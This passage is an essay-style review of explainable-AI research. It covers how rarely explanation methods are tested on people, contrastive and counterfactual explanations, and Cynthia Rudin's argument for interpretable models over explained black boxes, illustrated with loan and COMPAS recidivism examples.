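These are selected examples, and Lipton and Steinhardt acknowledge that they are speculating when they call the problem a growing trend. They also take seriously the worry that stricter standards would slow the field down or keep unusual ideas out of print, but they answer that many of the standards require only a few extra days of experiments and more careful writing. This is less true for explanation methods, because a proper test may involve recruiting doctors.

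### How many papers tested their explanations

Nauta and colleagues searched for words like "explain" and "interpret" in the titles of papers from twelve major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. They found 606 papers, of which 312 were relevant and introduced an explanation method. A third of these offered only anecdotal evidence, typically a few reasonable-looking examples that may have been cherry-picked. About 58 percent included a quantitative evaluation, and 22 percent a user study. Fewer than a quarter of the user studies, or about one paper in twenty overall, involved experts in the relevant field.

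Over the period, the share of papers with only anecdotes fell and the share with measurements rose slightly, but the share with user studies stayed at around 20 percent. Nauta and colleagues distinguish twelve properties of a good explanation, and most papers with measurements covered only one or two. Papers that covered only one property often measured coherence, meaning agreement with what people already believe, which is close to plausibility.

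For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched the Scopus database with a librarian's help and found 18,254 papers with terms for explainable AI in the title or abstract. Only 253 of those papers also had phrases such as "human experiment" or "user feedback" in the title or abstract. Three people scored each of the 253, discarded 16 as off topic, and found that 128, or 0.7 percent of the original 18,254, had tested their explanations on people.

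This figure is almost certainly too low. The search missed any experiment mentioned only in the body of a paper. It also looked for "human" or "user" near words like "test", "evaluation" and "interview", but not "study", so it would have missed an abstract that mentioned "a user study" and used none of the other phrases. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would bring the share to only 7 percent, but Nauta and colleagues' figure is about thirty times their original one.

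The two counts also have different denominators. Suh and colleagues included papers that use explanations for scientific discovery, though they admit such papers may not need a user study. Moshkovitz and colleagues' analysis of papers from 2023 and 2024, described above for its count of definitions, gives a third figure.

| Survey | Papers | Who or what classified them | Tested on people |
|---|---|---|---|
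| Nauta and colleagues | 312 that introduced a method, from 12 conferences | Researchers | 22% |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 in the Scopus database | A keyword search, then researchers | 0.7% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 from 3 conferences | A language model | 11% |

Moshkovitz and colleagues applied the same procedure to two 2025 conferences on computer vision and language processing, and found that about a fifth of the papers claimed to include a user study. Between a tenth and a fifth therefore seems a fair estimate for papers at leading AI conferences. That share is low for a field that promises to make models understandable to people, and there is little sign that it has grown since 2016.

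Papers that included a user study often still had weak evidence. Among the 128 papers that passed Suh and colleagues' check, 13 did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many just asked participants whether something was explainable, or had them compare the new explanation with an obviously bad one with grammatical or logical errors. Citing the case for testing made little difference. Eleven of the 253 papers cited an earlier, much smaller literature scan by Miller and colleagues, which had found no such tests, and five of those eleven ran none.

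A paper can be good without a user study. Doshi-Velez and Kim asked that the evaluation match the claim. Someone who claims to help doctors should test the method with doctors, but someone who claims only to have made a well-tested type of model more accurate doesn't need a user study. Claims about faithfulness likewise need tests of faithfulness, which 56 percent of the papers in Moshkovitz and colleagues' sample reported. None of these surveys measured the share of papers whose evidence fits their claims, which would be more informative.

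### Falsifiable explanations

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued that researchers relied too much on intuition and had sometimes fooled themselves into seeing progress. Leavitt and Morcos wanted researchers to use intuitions as starting points for falsifiable hypotheses, meaning ones that an experiment could refute.

In May 2026, Lee, Liu and colleagues argued in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that claims about a model's inner workings should be falsifiable, should hold up when others repeat the analysis or vary the inputs, and should predict how the model will behave in new situations. If researchers met these standards, they could use explanations to detect when a model gives good answers for bad reasons.

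Their example is a program that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and chooses *el doctor*, the masculine form. Researchers find that a neuron, one small unit of the network, produces the masculine word and becomes active for doctors. This looks like bias, but if all the doctors in the training data are men and all the men are doctors, the neuron may instead be responding to the person's sex, which would be harmless. Distinguishing the two interpretations requires an example that isn't in the training data, such as a sentence about a woman who is a doctor, for which they predict different results.

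Lee and colleagues judged four families of methods by these standards, and none met all three. Attention weights, which show how heavily a network draws on each word, failed all three. Concept bottleneck models, which make predictions from concepts that experts have named, did better. They are falsifiable because someone can correct a concept and see whether the prediction changes as expected, and experts who did this with knee X-rays improved the results. But the ratings are the researchers' own judgments, and five of the twelve are "maybe".

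Moshkovitz and colleagues also want falsifiable claims, and include them in a checklist for authors, along with a precise objective, a test of faithfulness, a concrete use and an evaluation in the intended setting. They surveyed 34 people who had worked with post-hoc methods. When choosing a method, 53 percent had considered ease of use or good documentation, while 29 percent had considered whether rigorous research supported it. About 44 percent said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and nearly a quarter had not checked whether their explanations were correct.

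Yet more than three-quarters of respondents found the explanations moderately or significantly helpful. Moshkovitz and colleagues caution that satisfied users may have been more willing to answer, and that earlier research had found people enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstood. The users may also be right, since an explanation that helps someone find a real bug is useful even if nobody has validated the method.

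Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to test for each task whether sparser or more stable explanations help people do better, instead of assuming they do. Doshi-Velez and Kim, whom they cite, raised the same problem in 2017 when they asked which proxies suit which real-world applications. Moshkovitz and colleagues suspect that the cost and slowness of user studies deter machine learning researchers from running them. They do not oppose new methods, but they want reviewers to accept a well-designed evaluation as a contribution even without one.

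## The case for building on the social sciences

Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) argued in *Explainable AI: Beware of Inmates Running the Asylum* that most researchers in the field started from their own idea of a good explanation. More experiments with people would not help much if researchers kept doing this. The subtitle borrows from a book by Alan Cooper, who blamed badly designed software on programmers who designed it for themselves. Miller and his colleagues argued that the experts who understand a model best are similarly poor judges of what will make sense to its users. Philosophers and psychologists had already spent decades studying how people explain things to each other.

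### A scan of a reading list

To find out whether anyone was using that work, they scored papers from a 23-paper reading list for a 2017 workshop on explainable AI. They left out one, a survey of the psychology of explanation, and judged 17 of the other 22 to be on topic.

A paper got 1 point if it cited research on how people explain things, provided that research rested on behavioral experiments and either appeared outside computer science or added to the general understanding of explanation. It got 2 points if it also described an explanation-generating algorithm that its authors had derived from such research. Of the 17 papers, 11 got no points, four got 1 and one got 2. The last had a reference that the scorers could not find. The scorers also checked for experiments with people. Of the 14 papers that had something to test, only four had tested it on people.

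Miller and colleagues called the scan illustrative and far from comprehensive. The one paper with 2 points was a survey, which didn't fit well with a scoring rule about algorithms. In the scan's favor, other researchers had compiled the list, and Miller and colleagues had contributed nothing to it. But the scores measured where ideas came from, not their quality. The LIME paper got no points for social science, yet Miller and colleagues praised it because Ribeiro and colleagues had run their own experiments to learn how people judge explanations. Miller and colleagues doubted that many researchers could do the same, and thought the rest should start from what psychologists already knew.

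### What people want to know when they ask why

Miller's survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017, published in a journal in 2019) drew on more than 250 publications to set out what social scientists had learned about explanation. The most important finding is that explanations are contrastive. People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else they had in mind, which philosophers call the foil. "Because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door instead of leaving it closed, but not why she opened it instead of turning on the air conditioning, since being hot is a reason for both.

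A contrastive question is often easier to answer than a plain one. To explain why a program labeled a picture "spider" and not "beetle", it is enough to mention the eight legs, because beetles have six. But people often don't state the foil (here, "beetle"), so the program has to ask or guess. Some philosophers also deny that every question has a foil, because they think people sometimes just want to know how something came about.

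People also select only a few of an event's causes when they explain it. One experiment used a story about a fatal car crash that contained more than 20 events and 30 causes in a few paragraphs, but people explain such a crash with one or two causes. They favor causes that are unusual or that somebody intended. The fire in the Challenger disaster needed both faulty seals and oxygen from the atmosphere, but the seals seem a better explanation because oxygen is present at every launch.

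Miller's third finding is that people care more about causes than probabilities. A student who asks why she got 50 percent on an exam will not be satisfied to hear that most students did. Finally, explanation is a kind of conversation, in which people expect to hear only what is relevant and new to them. A system that explains every decision unprompted will probably become more annoying as its users learn how it works.

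Most of this evidence comes from people explaining accidents, illnesses and each other's behavior. Expecting them to treat software similarly is reasonable, but it is an inference. One of the few studies of software in the survey fits the second finding poorly. Kulesza and colleagues gave people song recommendations with explanations that varied in correctness and completeness. People liked the correct but incomplete explanations least, and asked for more clarification when they got them.

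### A refused loan

An invented lender gives applicants points and approves anyone with at least 60. The average applicant has 65. A woman who wants to borrow $12,000 has 56, so the lender refuses her. For a simple sum like this, and treating the features as independent, SHAP multiplies the points for each feature by the applicant's distance from the average:

| Feature | Applicant | Average | Points | Feature score |
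|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 2 | 1 | −6 each | −6 |
| Monthly income | $2,800 | $3,200 | +1 per $100 | −4 |
| Years in current job | 1 | 4 | +1 each | −3 |
| Existing debt | $6,000 | $8,000 | −1 per $1,000 | +2 |
| Loan requested | $12,000 | $14,000 | −1 per $1,000 | +2 |

The scores add up to −9, the gap between 65 and 56. But they compare the woman with the average applicant, and she wants to know why the lender refused her instead of approving her. She was four points short. She would have got the loan with $400 more in monthly income, or if she had asked for $8,000. The feature scores would hardly have led her to the second answer, because in those scores the size of the loan counts in her favor.

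The answer changes with the foil. Suppose the lender approved her neighbor, whose application was identical except that he had never missed a payment. If she asks why he got a loan and she didn't, the answer is her two missed payments, not her income. Glenn Rodríguez used the same reasoning when he found an inmate whose COMPAS answers differed from his only on question 19.

*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) repeats the complaint about inmates and the asylum, and gives a more extreme example. A rejected applicant gets a SHAP list of the 100 most important features, when $200 more income would have been enough for approval.

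### Counterfactuals and models with limits

The extra $400 of income and the smaller loan are both counterfactual explanations of the woman's refusal. Sandra Wachter and colleagues proposed a general way of finding such explanations in 2017, and demonstrated it on law school admissions and the risk of diabetes. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, write it as a search for the altered input *c* that solves

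min over *c*, max over λ: λ(f(*c*) − T)² + d(*c*, *x*)

In the loan example, *x* is the real application, *c* is an altered one, f(*c*) is the number of points *c* receives, and T is the target of 60. The distance d(*c*, *x*) keeps the changes small. The first term penalizes applications that miss the target, and raising λ increases that penalty until the search finds one that reaches it. Either a higher income or a smaller loan would get the woman to 60, so the choice between them depends on d, and somebody has to decide how d weighs a dollar of income against a dollar of borrowing.

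Anyone can test an explanation from Wachter's method by submitting the altered application and seeing whether the lender approves it, because the method doesn't approximate the lender's model. LIME and other surrogates do, and Mittelstadt and colleagues compare them to scientific models, which are accurate only within limits. Engineers use Newton's physics every day, for example, but satellite navigation would fail without corrections from relativity. Engineers know about such limits, but a borrower who is given a surrogate as "the explanation" probably doesn't.

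The limits also depend on choices that the recipient never sees. A method that tests which parts of a picture matter has to replace them with something. If it replaces them with gray, areas that were already gray seem to have no effect. If it blurs them, the colors survive, and the classifier seems to ignore color. Mittelstadt and colleagues think experts can use surrogates to answer their own "what if" questions, but only if somebody has tested and documented where the surrogates are accurate.

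A counterfactual has the opposite weakness, because it is exact but describes only one alternative. That alternative may be irrelevant to the person asking, and it may also be convenient for whoever provides the explanation. In another of Martens and colleagues' examples, a bank tells a woman that she would have been approved with a higher income, ten more years in her job and a much smaller loan. This is true, but she would also have been approved if she had been a man, and the bank leaves that out.

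### Explanations that persuade

A serious drawback of fitting explanations to people is that they can prefer a simple explanation to a more likely one. Some of the best evidence for this is in Miller's survey. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo told participants about a patient whose symptoms could come from one disease or from several, and they preferred the single disease. They still tended to prefer it when she told them how common each disease was, even though those figures made the combination more likely. The combination had to be much more likely before they chose it. The preference weakened when she gave them the probability of the combination directly.

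A method designed to suit these participants might name one cause when the model had used three. Miller accepted something close to this, suggesting in the survey that simplicity and agreement with what people already believe could matter as much as likelihood, or more, if the goal is trust. Miller also says that a less likely but more convincing explanation may be better if the aim is to prompt some positive action. Elsewhere the survey makes truth a necessary condition for a good explanation, but a claim can meet that condition merely because the listener considers it likely, so this is still poor advice for anyone explaining a risk score to a judge.

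Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, distinguishes descriptive explanations, which match the model as closely as their form allows, from persuasive ones, which give up some of that match to suit the user. Herman describes how a field could come to favor persuasive explanations without anyone intending it. If researchers judge methods by how well users understand and trust them, persuasive methods may score higher. Journals would then publish those methods and other researchers would copy them, and after a few rounds nobody would know how much of their success came from telling people what they expected to hear.

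The better of Herman's two remedies is to work in two steps. Researchers first build the most accurate explanation they can, perhaps a decision tree forty levels deep, and then cut it to ten levels so that people can read it. If the full tree agrees with the model in 97 percent of cases and the short one in 90 percent, everyone can see that shortening the tree lowered agreement by seven percentage points. The other remedy is to write the user's expectations into the formula that the method optimizes, with a weight for how strongly users trust their own judgment. Herman admits that recording what users know would be expensive and could easily miss something important.

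Herman offered an argument but no experiment. The definition of "persuasive" is also very broad, covering both an honest summary and a flattering falsehood. Still, the mechanism is believable, and it counts against user studies as well as for them. Forced-choice studies are more vulnerable to it than simulation tasks.

The objection weakens the case for contrastive explanation much less. The foil determines which question the explanation answers, and the answer can still be accurate. Explanations can also remain selective, since nobody can read a complete account of a large model, but it matters who selects the reasons. Mittelstadt and colleagues warned that explainers could choose reasons that discourage people from contesting a decision, and they proposed dialogue as the remedy. In a dialogue, a woman could ask the bank what it would have decided if she were a man.

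### Evidence instead of recommendations

Miller was at first mainly interested in giving computer users contrastive explanations, which *Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018) defined mathematically for classification and planning. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) called the approach "persuasive". By then, several experiments had found that people followed wrong recommendations and paid little attention to the explanations. A contrastive explanation gives reasons for the machine's choice and against the alternatives, so it does little to help someone who suspects that one of the alternatives is right.

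Miller proposed that in important decisions the machine should usually make no recommendation. Instead, the person picks a hypothesis, and the machine lays out the evidence for and against it. In a mock-up for diagnosing skin lesions, the program narrows seven possible diagnoses to three. A doctor who selects basal cell carcinoma sees that the lesion's position, color, scarring and bleeding support it, while its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of color count against it. Miller cites a study of trainee anesthesiologists in which the best performers jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. Those who fixed on one idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind did not do much better.

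Miller conceded that people who ignore explanations might ignore evidence too, and that the approach would take more effort. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, also notes the extra effort. The approach doesn't make the evidence faithful either, because it often uses the same feature attributions as before, sorted into evidence for and against.

*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on 302 people, who judged whether the prices of twelve houses were low, medium or high. The study measured evidence by how much more common a feature is at one price level than at the others. If 60 percent of low-priced houses were old but only 20 percent of the rest were, being old would count as log 3, or about 1.1, in favor of "low". The Brier score in the table measures the error in people's stated probabilities, so lower is better.

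| What participants saw | Brier score | Agreed with the model when it was wrong | Disagreed when it was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and its evidence | 0.29 | 74% | 18% |
| The same evidence, recommendation hidden | 0.30 | 54% | 41% |
| Evidence on all three price levels | 0.27 | 53% | 24% |

Miller's approach performed better, by a small but statistically significant margin, and took no longer. But the researchers had chosen the houses so that the model was wrong about half of them, so resisting it helped more often than it normally would. If people behaved the same way with a model that was right nine times out of ten, those who saw recommendations would make these two mistakes in about 23 percent of cases, and those who saw all the evidence would make them in about 27 percent. Evidence can also mislead people. All the evidence for one expensive house pointed to a medium price,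 and every participant chose that price.

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, got a less encouraging result in an experiment that, unlike Le and colleagues', included a group without any AI. The 375 participants estimated how likely each of four people was to earn more than the median income. Those who could open the evidence for and against had the worst average Brier score, 0.23, compared with 0.20 for people working alone and 0.17 for those who saw only a recommendation. These differences were not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that the approach does harm. But only 63 percent of the people who had to click to see the evidence opened both sides every time, which is the problem Miller had feared.

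In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) studied how people decide as well as how often they are right. They asked 290 people, some of whom had help from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time, whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who saw the AI's recommendations needed less evidence to say yes, especially if the recommendations came with explanations. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation needed about as much as those without AI.

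Benk and Miller call this shift a "hidden bias" because it could lead a forensic analyst to accuse more innocent people without any change in overall accuracy. But zero is neutral on their scale, and people without AI scored about 1.16, so they were very reluctant to say yes. Recommendations with explanations moved people 0.34 closer to neutral. This greater willingness to say yes would be bad in a criminal investigation but possibly good in cancer screening, where a missed case may be worse than a false alarm. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 49 seconds per decision, against 29 for people who saw only a recommendation, and were no more accurate.

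## Rudin's argument for interpretable models in high-stakes decisions

Miller's proposal changes what people see but leaves the black box in place. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, wanted to replace it. Rudin (2018) argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that trying to explain black boxes would probably perpetuate bad practices and could seriously harm society. The paper appeared in a journal in 2019, after a workshop version whose title began with "Please".

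The argument goes roughly like this:

1. No separate explanation can match a black box completely, so some explanations will be wrong.
2. When a decision can cost people their freedom or their health, they need an explanation they can rely on in their own case.
3. An inherently interpretable model supplies its own explanation, which is faithful because it is the calculation itself.
4. For most decisions of this kind, somebody can build an interpretable model that predicts about as well as a black box.
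5. Therefore, people should use the interpretable model and not a black box with an explanation attached.

Rudin limited her argument to high-stakes decisions and to finding faults in models. Analysts could still use a black box while developing a model, for instance to learn how much accuracy to aim for. She accepted that some high-stakes problem might require a black box, but had not found one in her work on health care, criminal justice, energy and finance. She therefore suggested that nobody be allowed to deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performed equally well. A weaker version would only require organizations to report how accurate interpretable models were on the same task.

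The argument depends heavily on the fourth premise. If no interpretable model performs nearly as well as the black box, the flaws of explanations are a reason for caution, but they don't provide an alternative.

### Must explanations be wrong?

Rudin writes that explanations "must be wrong" because a perfect one would make the black box unnecessary. If a short list of rules gave the same answer as a neural network for every defendant, a court could use the list instead. So if a court needs the network, any simpler account of it must differ from the network's answer for at least one defendant.

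This argument holds for a surrogate that replaces the whole model, but not for an explanation of a single prediction. LIME's formula could match the black box exactly for everyone who resembles a particular defendant, and the court would still need the black box for everyone else. A partial explanation, such as the one about the Monday form, can also be accurate about the part it covers.

Rudin also objects that if a surrogate agrees with the black box 90 percent of the time, it is wrong 10 percent of the time, so people can trust neither the explanation nor the black box. Out of 1,000 defendants, 100 would get an explanation that implied the opposite of their rating. But anyone who can run both models can find these 100 cases by comparing the predictions, and can withhold the explanations. The other 900 explanations are more worrying, because two models can make the same prediction for different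 reasons.

### Equal predictions from different features

Rudin's example is a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, without using race. Both features are correlated with race in the datasets she knows, so a surrogate could imitate the model fairly well by predicting that black defendants will be arrested. Here is an extreme case with six invented defendants and a model that uses only prior arrests:

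| Defendant | Race | Prior arrests | Model: high risk if three or more prior arrests | Surrogate: high risk if black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Black | 5 | High | High |
| B | Black | 4 | High | High |
| C | Black | 3 | High | High |
| D | White | 2 | Low | Low |
| E | White | 1 | Low | Low |
| F | White | 0 | Low | Low |

The surrogate has 100 percent fidelity on these people, but "high risk because he is black" is a false explanation of how the model rated defendant A. A white defendant with four prior arrests would show the difference, since the model would rate him high and the surrogate would rate him low. If the data contain nobody like him, someone has to make up such a defendant and run the model on him, which outsiders could not do with COMPAS.

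Rudin thinks ProPublica made this kind of mistake. To see whether race mattered beyond other factors, ProPublica fitted a logistic regression, a formula for the chance that COMPAS would rate someone as medium or high risk. Its inputs were race, sex, age group, number of prior offenses, seriousness of the charge and whether the person reoffended within two years. For a white man aged 25 to 45 who faces a felony charge, has no prior offenses and does not reoffend, the published coefficients give a 17.9 percent chance of a medium or high rating. For an otherwise identical black man they give 25.9 percent, which is the source of ProPublica's figure of "45 percent more likely." If both men had five prior offenses, the black man would be about 26 percent more likely to get such a rating.

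For Rudin, this regression is a surrogate for COMPAS. Its use of race does not show that COMPAS uses race, because COMPAS may depend on a factor correlated with race that the regression omits or represents badly. In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) suggested that this factor was age. According to the documentation, each year of age lowers the raw COMPAS score by a fixed amount. If so, the lowest scores at each age, which should belong to people with no earlier record, would form a straight line. Instead, they fell by about 0.056 a year up to age 33, by 0.032 a year up to 50 and by 0.021 a year after that. After subtracting this curve from the scores, the researchers found that the remainder did not necessarily depend on race.

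Their reconstruction is itself an attempt to explain a black box from outside, and it depends on several assumptions. They had none of the defendants' answers about work, education or drug use, and they admit that only the designers of COMPAS could check their hypotheses. They also describe ProPublica's analysis as assuming a linear effect of age, although the published regression used three age groups. Age groups can still cause a similar problem. A 26-year-old and a 44-year-old fall in the same group, so if black defendants in that group tend to be younger than the others, the regression will attribute some of the effect of age to race.

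Rudin is therefore right about the inference, but she has not shown that COMPAS ignores race. She and her colleagues say only that COMPAS may not depend on race beyond race's correlation with age and criminal history. They also note that its questionnaire asks how hard it is to find a job above minimum wage, which is close to asking about social class. ProPublica's wording was more careful than Rudin's summary of it. ProPublica called race "predictive" of a higher score, which is a claim about correlation.

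The criticism also does not affect ProPublica's best-known finding, because ProPublica calculated the gap in error rates by counting defendants, not by using a surrogate model. Rudin and colleagues respond to that finding with a different argument, showing that a model based only on age is just as unfair by the same measure. Unequal error rates therefore do not prove that a model uses race, but they may still be a good reason not to use the model, since a defendant wrongly rated high-risk suffers the same harm whichever feature was responsible.

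Part of Rudin's remedy is to rename many so-called explanations "summaries of predictions" or "trends", because they describe how predictions vary with the features, not how the model calculates them. ProPublica's regression would be unobjectionable if it were described this way.

### Missing details and extra work

An explanation can also be correct but leave out too much to be useful. Rudin shows a photograph of a husky with two maps of the areas that a network relied on, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The two maps look almost the same. They show which parts of the image the network used but not how it used them. Researchers usually publish only the map for the correct label, so readers can't see that the map for the wrong label would look much the same.

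For some purposes, it is enough to know which part of an image a network uses. Rudin describes a network for reading chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable", which was printed on the image to identify the type of equipment. She writes that an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", would have revealed this. A map highlighting that word would be a useful warning even if it didn't show how the network reached its prediction. A map like this would be much less useful for deciding whether a shadow on the lung was cancer.

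Another objection concerns information that the model lacks. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, which judges are supposed to take into account themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know it is left out. They could learn this from a published list of inputs, even if the formula stayed secret, but they still wouldn't know how far to adjust the score. A transparent formula helps more because judges can see how much each of the other facts counts, though they must still decide how many points an unusually brutal robbery deserves.

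Complicated models also give people more chances to make mistakes. Rudin calculates that if staff get 1 percent of entries wrong, more than half of COMPAS forms, which have over 130 entries, will contain an error. For 130 entries with independent errors, the figure is about 73 percent. But the general recidivism score seems to use only 26 questionnaire items and two ages, according to Rudin, Wang and Coker's list, which lowers the figure to about 25 percent. A model with five inputs would have an error in about 5 percent of cases. One wrong answer was enough to harm Glenn Rodríguez. This is a good argument for short forms, but a neural network with five inputs would have the same advantage.

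Finally, adding an explanation gives developers two models to debug. If LIME reports that a loan model penalizes high incomes, the loan model may be faulty, or LIME may have fitted it badly. With an interpretable model, developers can look at the weight on income.

### DARPA's chart

Many researchers considered these drawbacks unavoidable in accurate models. The 2016 announcement of DARPA's explainable AI program included a chart of model types in which explainability fell as performance rose. Rudin objected that the chart was not based on data and that its axes had no units. She also questioned whether it would be fair to compare a decision tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018.

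An illustration in a call for proposals doesn't have to be based on an experiment. Rudin's larger complaint was that belief in a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability stopped researchers from trying to build interpretable models. She also thought comparing algorithms on a fixed dataset missed how people improve models in practice. When she helped predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the records included free-text trouble tickets and accounts of cables dating back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1 percent. The team gained much more by interpreting the results, finding errors in the data and starting again.

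Rudin also gave a theoretical reason to expect accurate interpretable models. Many different models often fit a limited dataset about equally well, and she calls these models, taken together, the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains an interpretable model. The argument doesn't guarantee that such a model exists or that anyone can find it, and Rudin presents it as a theory that might not hold. She expects it to apply mainly to data with meaningful features, such as age or number of arrests, and accepts that deep learning has major advantages for images.

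For images, she recommends neural networks with some interpretability built in. One that she helped develop identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with typical parts from its training images, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow, and adding up the similarities. The network bases its prediction on these comparisons, but a viewer may still not know why it rates two heads as similar.

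### Who profits from secrecy

Rudin argues that courts buy complicated models, even if simple ones are often good enough, because a company can charge for a secret formula but hardly for a few rules that a judge could memorize. The company also doesn't bear the consequences if a wrong score lengthens someone's prison sentence. During the 2018 California wildfires, Google displayed air-quality ratings from the company BreezoMeter, whose proprietary model rated the air ideal for outdoor activities while people were finding ash on their cars. Outsiders could not find out what had gone wrong.

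COMPAS is an odd example for a paper about explanation methods, because its documentation suggests that it would be interpretable if its owner published it. No surrogate or new model would be needed. Rudin recognizes the difference between a secret model and a complicated one, and adds that companies that want to keep a model secret have a reason to make it complicated, since competitors could easily work out a simple one.

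Defenders of secret models argue that secrecy rewards companies for research and stops people from gaming the score. To reward research, Rudin proposes paying developers a lump sum and releasing the model to the public, and she notes that academics already build such models for free. As for gaming, she argues that a well-designed score should improve only when what it measures improves, as when a borrower becomes more creditworthy by paying off debts. This answer works better for credit records than for questionnaires, where a defendant who knows the formula can lie.

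### Useful falsehoods and validated black boxes

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, disputes the claim that a false explanation must be unacceptable. Like Mittelstadt and colleagues, she compares explanations to simplified scientific models. The ideal gas law falsely assumes that gas particles do not interact, but it works well at low pressure and high temperature, where their interactions hardly matter. A Dutch model of nitrogen pollution falsely assumed that emissions from roads spread only five kilometers. That distance mattered to the result, and the model put too much of the blame on farms.

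Sullivan proposes several ways to test whether an explanation distorts only what doesn't matter. One is to check that it gives the same predictions as the black box. Another is to remove the features it treats as irrelevant and see whether the black box still makes the same decision. The surrogate in the table passes the first test for all six defendants. But it fails the second for defendant A, because it treats prior arrests as irrelevant, and changing A's five arrests to zero changes the black box's rating from high to low.

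This is a better standard than perfect fidelity, but Sullivan concludes that the popular methods LIME and SHAP often fall short of it, partly because people can manipulate them to hide the most important feature. She knew of no experiment that had applied the removal test in this form. So she shares much of Rudin's distrust of these methods but rejects Rudin's reason for it.

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, make a more practical case. They argue that people already rely on experts whose stated reasons don't match how they reached a judgment. An approximate explanation may likewise help doctors predict how a system will respond to a change in the input, or notice when it is wrong. They cite an experiment in which radiologists using AI were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions with saliency maps than without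 them, but acknowledge that other experiments have found no benefit or even harm. The experiment also compared the same black box with and without explanations, whereas Rudin would want to know how the radiologists would have done with an interpretable model.

Some philosophers would judge models by their reliability and not require explanations. Sullivan counts London (2019) among them. London argues from medicine, where doctors often know that a treatment works without knowing why. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism. Doctors have also harmed patients by relying on plausible theories. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies because they believed that removing more tissue would prevent cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed otherwise. On this view, regulators should approve a model for a specific task after testing it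 on that task, as they do with drugs, and a blanket preference for simpler but less accurate models will lead to avoidable deaths.

London argues that, by this standard, the pneumonia model was unsuitable for deciding whom to treat but not wrong about patients with asthma. That is fair, but a hospital still has to notice the problem, which is easier if doctors can see that asthma lowers the model's risk score.

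London and Rudin disagree less than it seems. London objects to giving up accuracy, but Rudin's proposed rule applies only where no accuracy would be lost. They conflict when the black box predicts somewhat better. Even then, the model with better test scores may not lead to better treatment, because doctors who understand a slightly less accurate model may overrule it when it is wrong and treat more patients correctly. A trial could measure this by comparing patients' outcomes under each model.

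### After language models

In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024), Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues sought an alternative to both sides of the dispute. They described one camp as believing that only models designed to be explained can be explained, and the other as believing that black boxes can be explained too, though with difficulty. They thought neither camp had had much success. Companies often lack the expertise to build their own interpretable models, and many supposedly interpretable neural networks have only one readable part. Rudin had anticipated the first complaint, replying that the extra work costs less than a flawed high-stakes model. The second is harder to answer, and it applies to her bird classifier. Madsen and colleagues suggested, among other things, training models so that their explanations become faithful, but warned against taking that faithfulness for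 granted.

Swamy, Frej and Käser (2025), in *The Future of Human-Centric Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Is Not Post-Hoc Explanations*, agreed with Rudin about post-hoc methods but did not want to return to traditional models such as decision trees. One of their designs selects a few groups of features for each case and sends each group to a separate small network. The prediction can depend only on the selected groups, so the list of groups is accurate. As with the beer-review system that selected its own evidence, users still can't tell why the model chose those groups or what the small networks do with them. Swamy and colleagues also exaggerated their distance from Rudin, whose paper recommended interpretable neural networks as well as traditional models.

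Large language models are a bigger challenge to her fourth premise. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, accepts Rudin's criticism but argues that she wrote when people could still choose between an interpretable model and a black box. Leonelli argues that in many fields they no longer can, because a decision tree can't replace a language model. Leonelli would confine the language model to reading documents and writing up results. In a decision about welfare benefits, it would extract facts such as income and employment status, and a network of explicit probabilities approved by experts would do the reasoning. A claimant could then challenge a particular step. Leonelli admits that translating ordinary language into the network's variables is an unsolved problem. If the language model misreads a letter in a plausible way, the reasoning will be transparent but start from false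 information.

Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Rudin, later wrote in a 2026 paper that interpretable models are "preferred when feasible". They said language models have no known interpretable design, so post-hoc methods are often the only tools for understanding them. This position is compatible with Rudin's original rule, which prohibited a black box only where an equally good interpretable model existed, though it sounds milder than "stop explaining". Courts that predict rearrest from age and criminal history can still choose an interpretable model.

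## Measured comparisons of interpretable and black-box models

Judging by the Broward County data, a court could replace COMPAS with a short list of rules without losing accuracy. Comparisons like this are the main evidence that interpretable models can predict about as well as black boxes. In *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, Rudin and Carlson (2019) claim that almost all methods perform similarly in many fields, with computer vision as the main exception. They also claim that people can "pretty much always" find an accurate model that is interpretable, even among deep neural networks, but this claim has held up less well than the first.

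### A rule list for Broward County

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, presented CORELS, an algorithm that searches for the best possible list of if-then rules. The best list is the one with the lowest value of

R = error + λK

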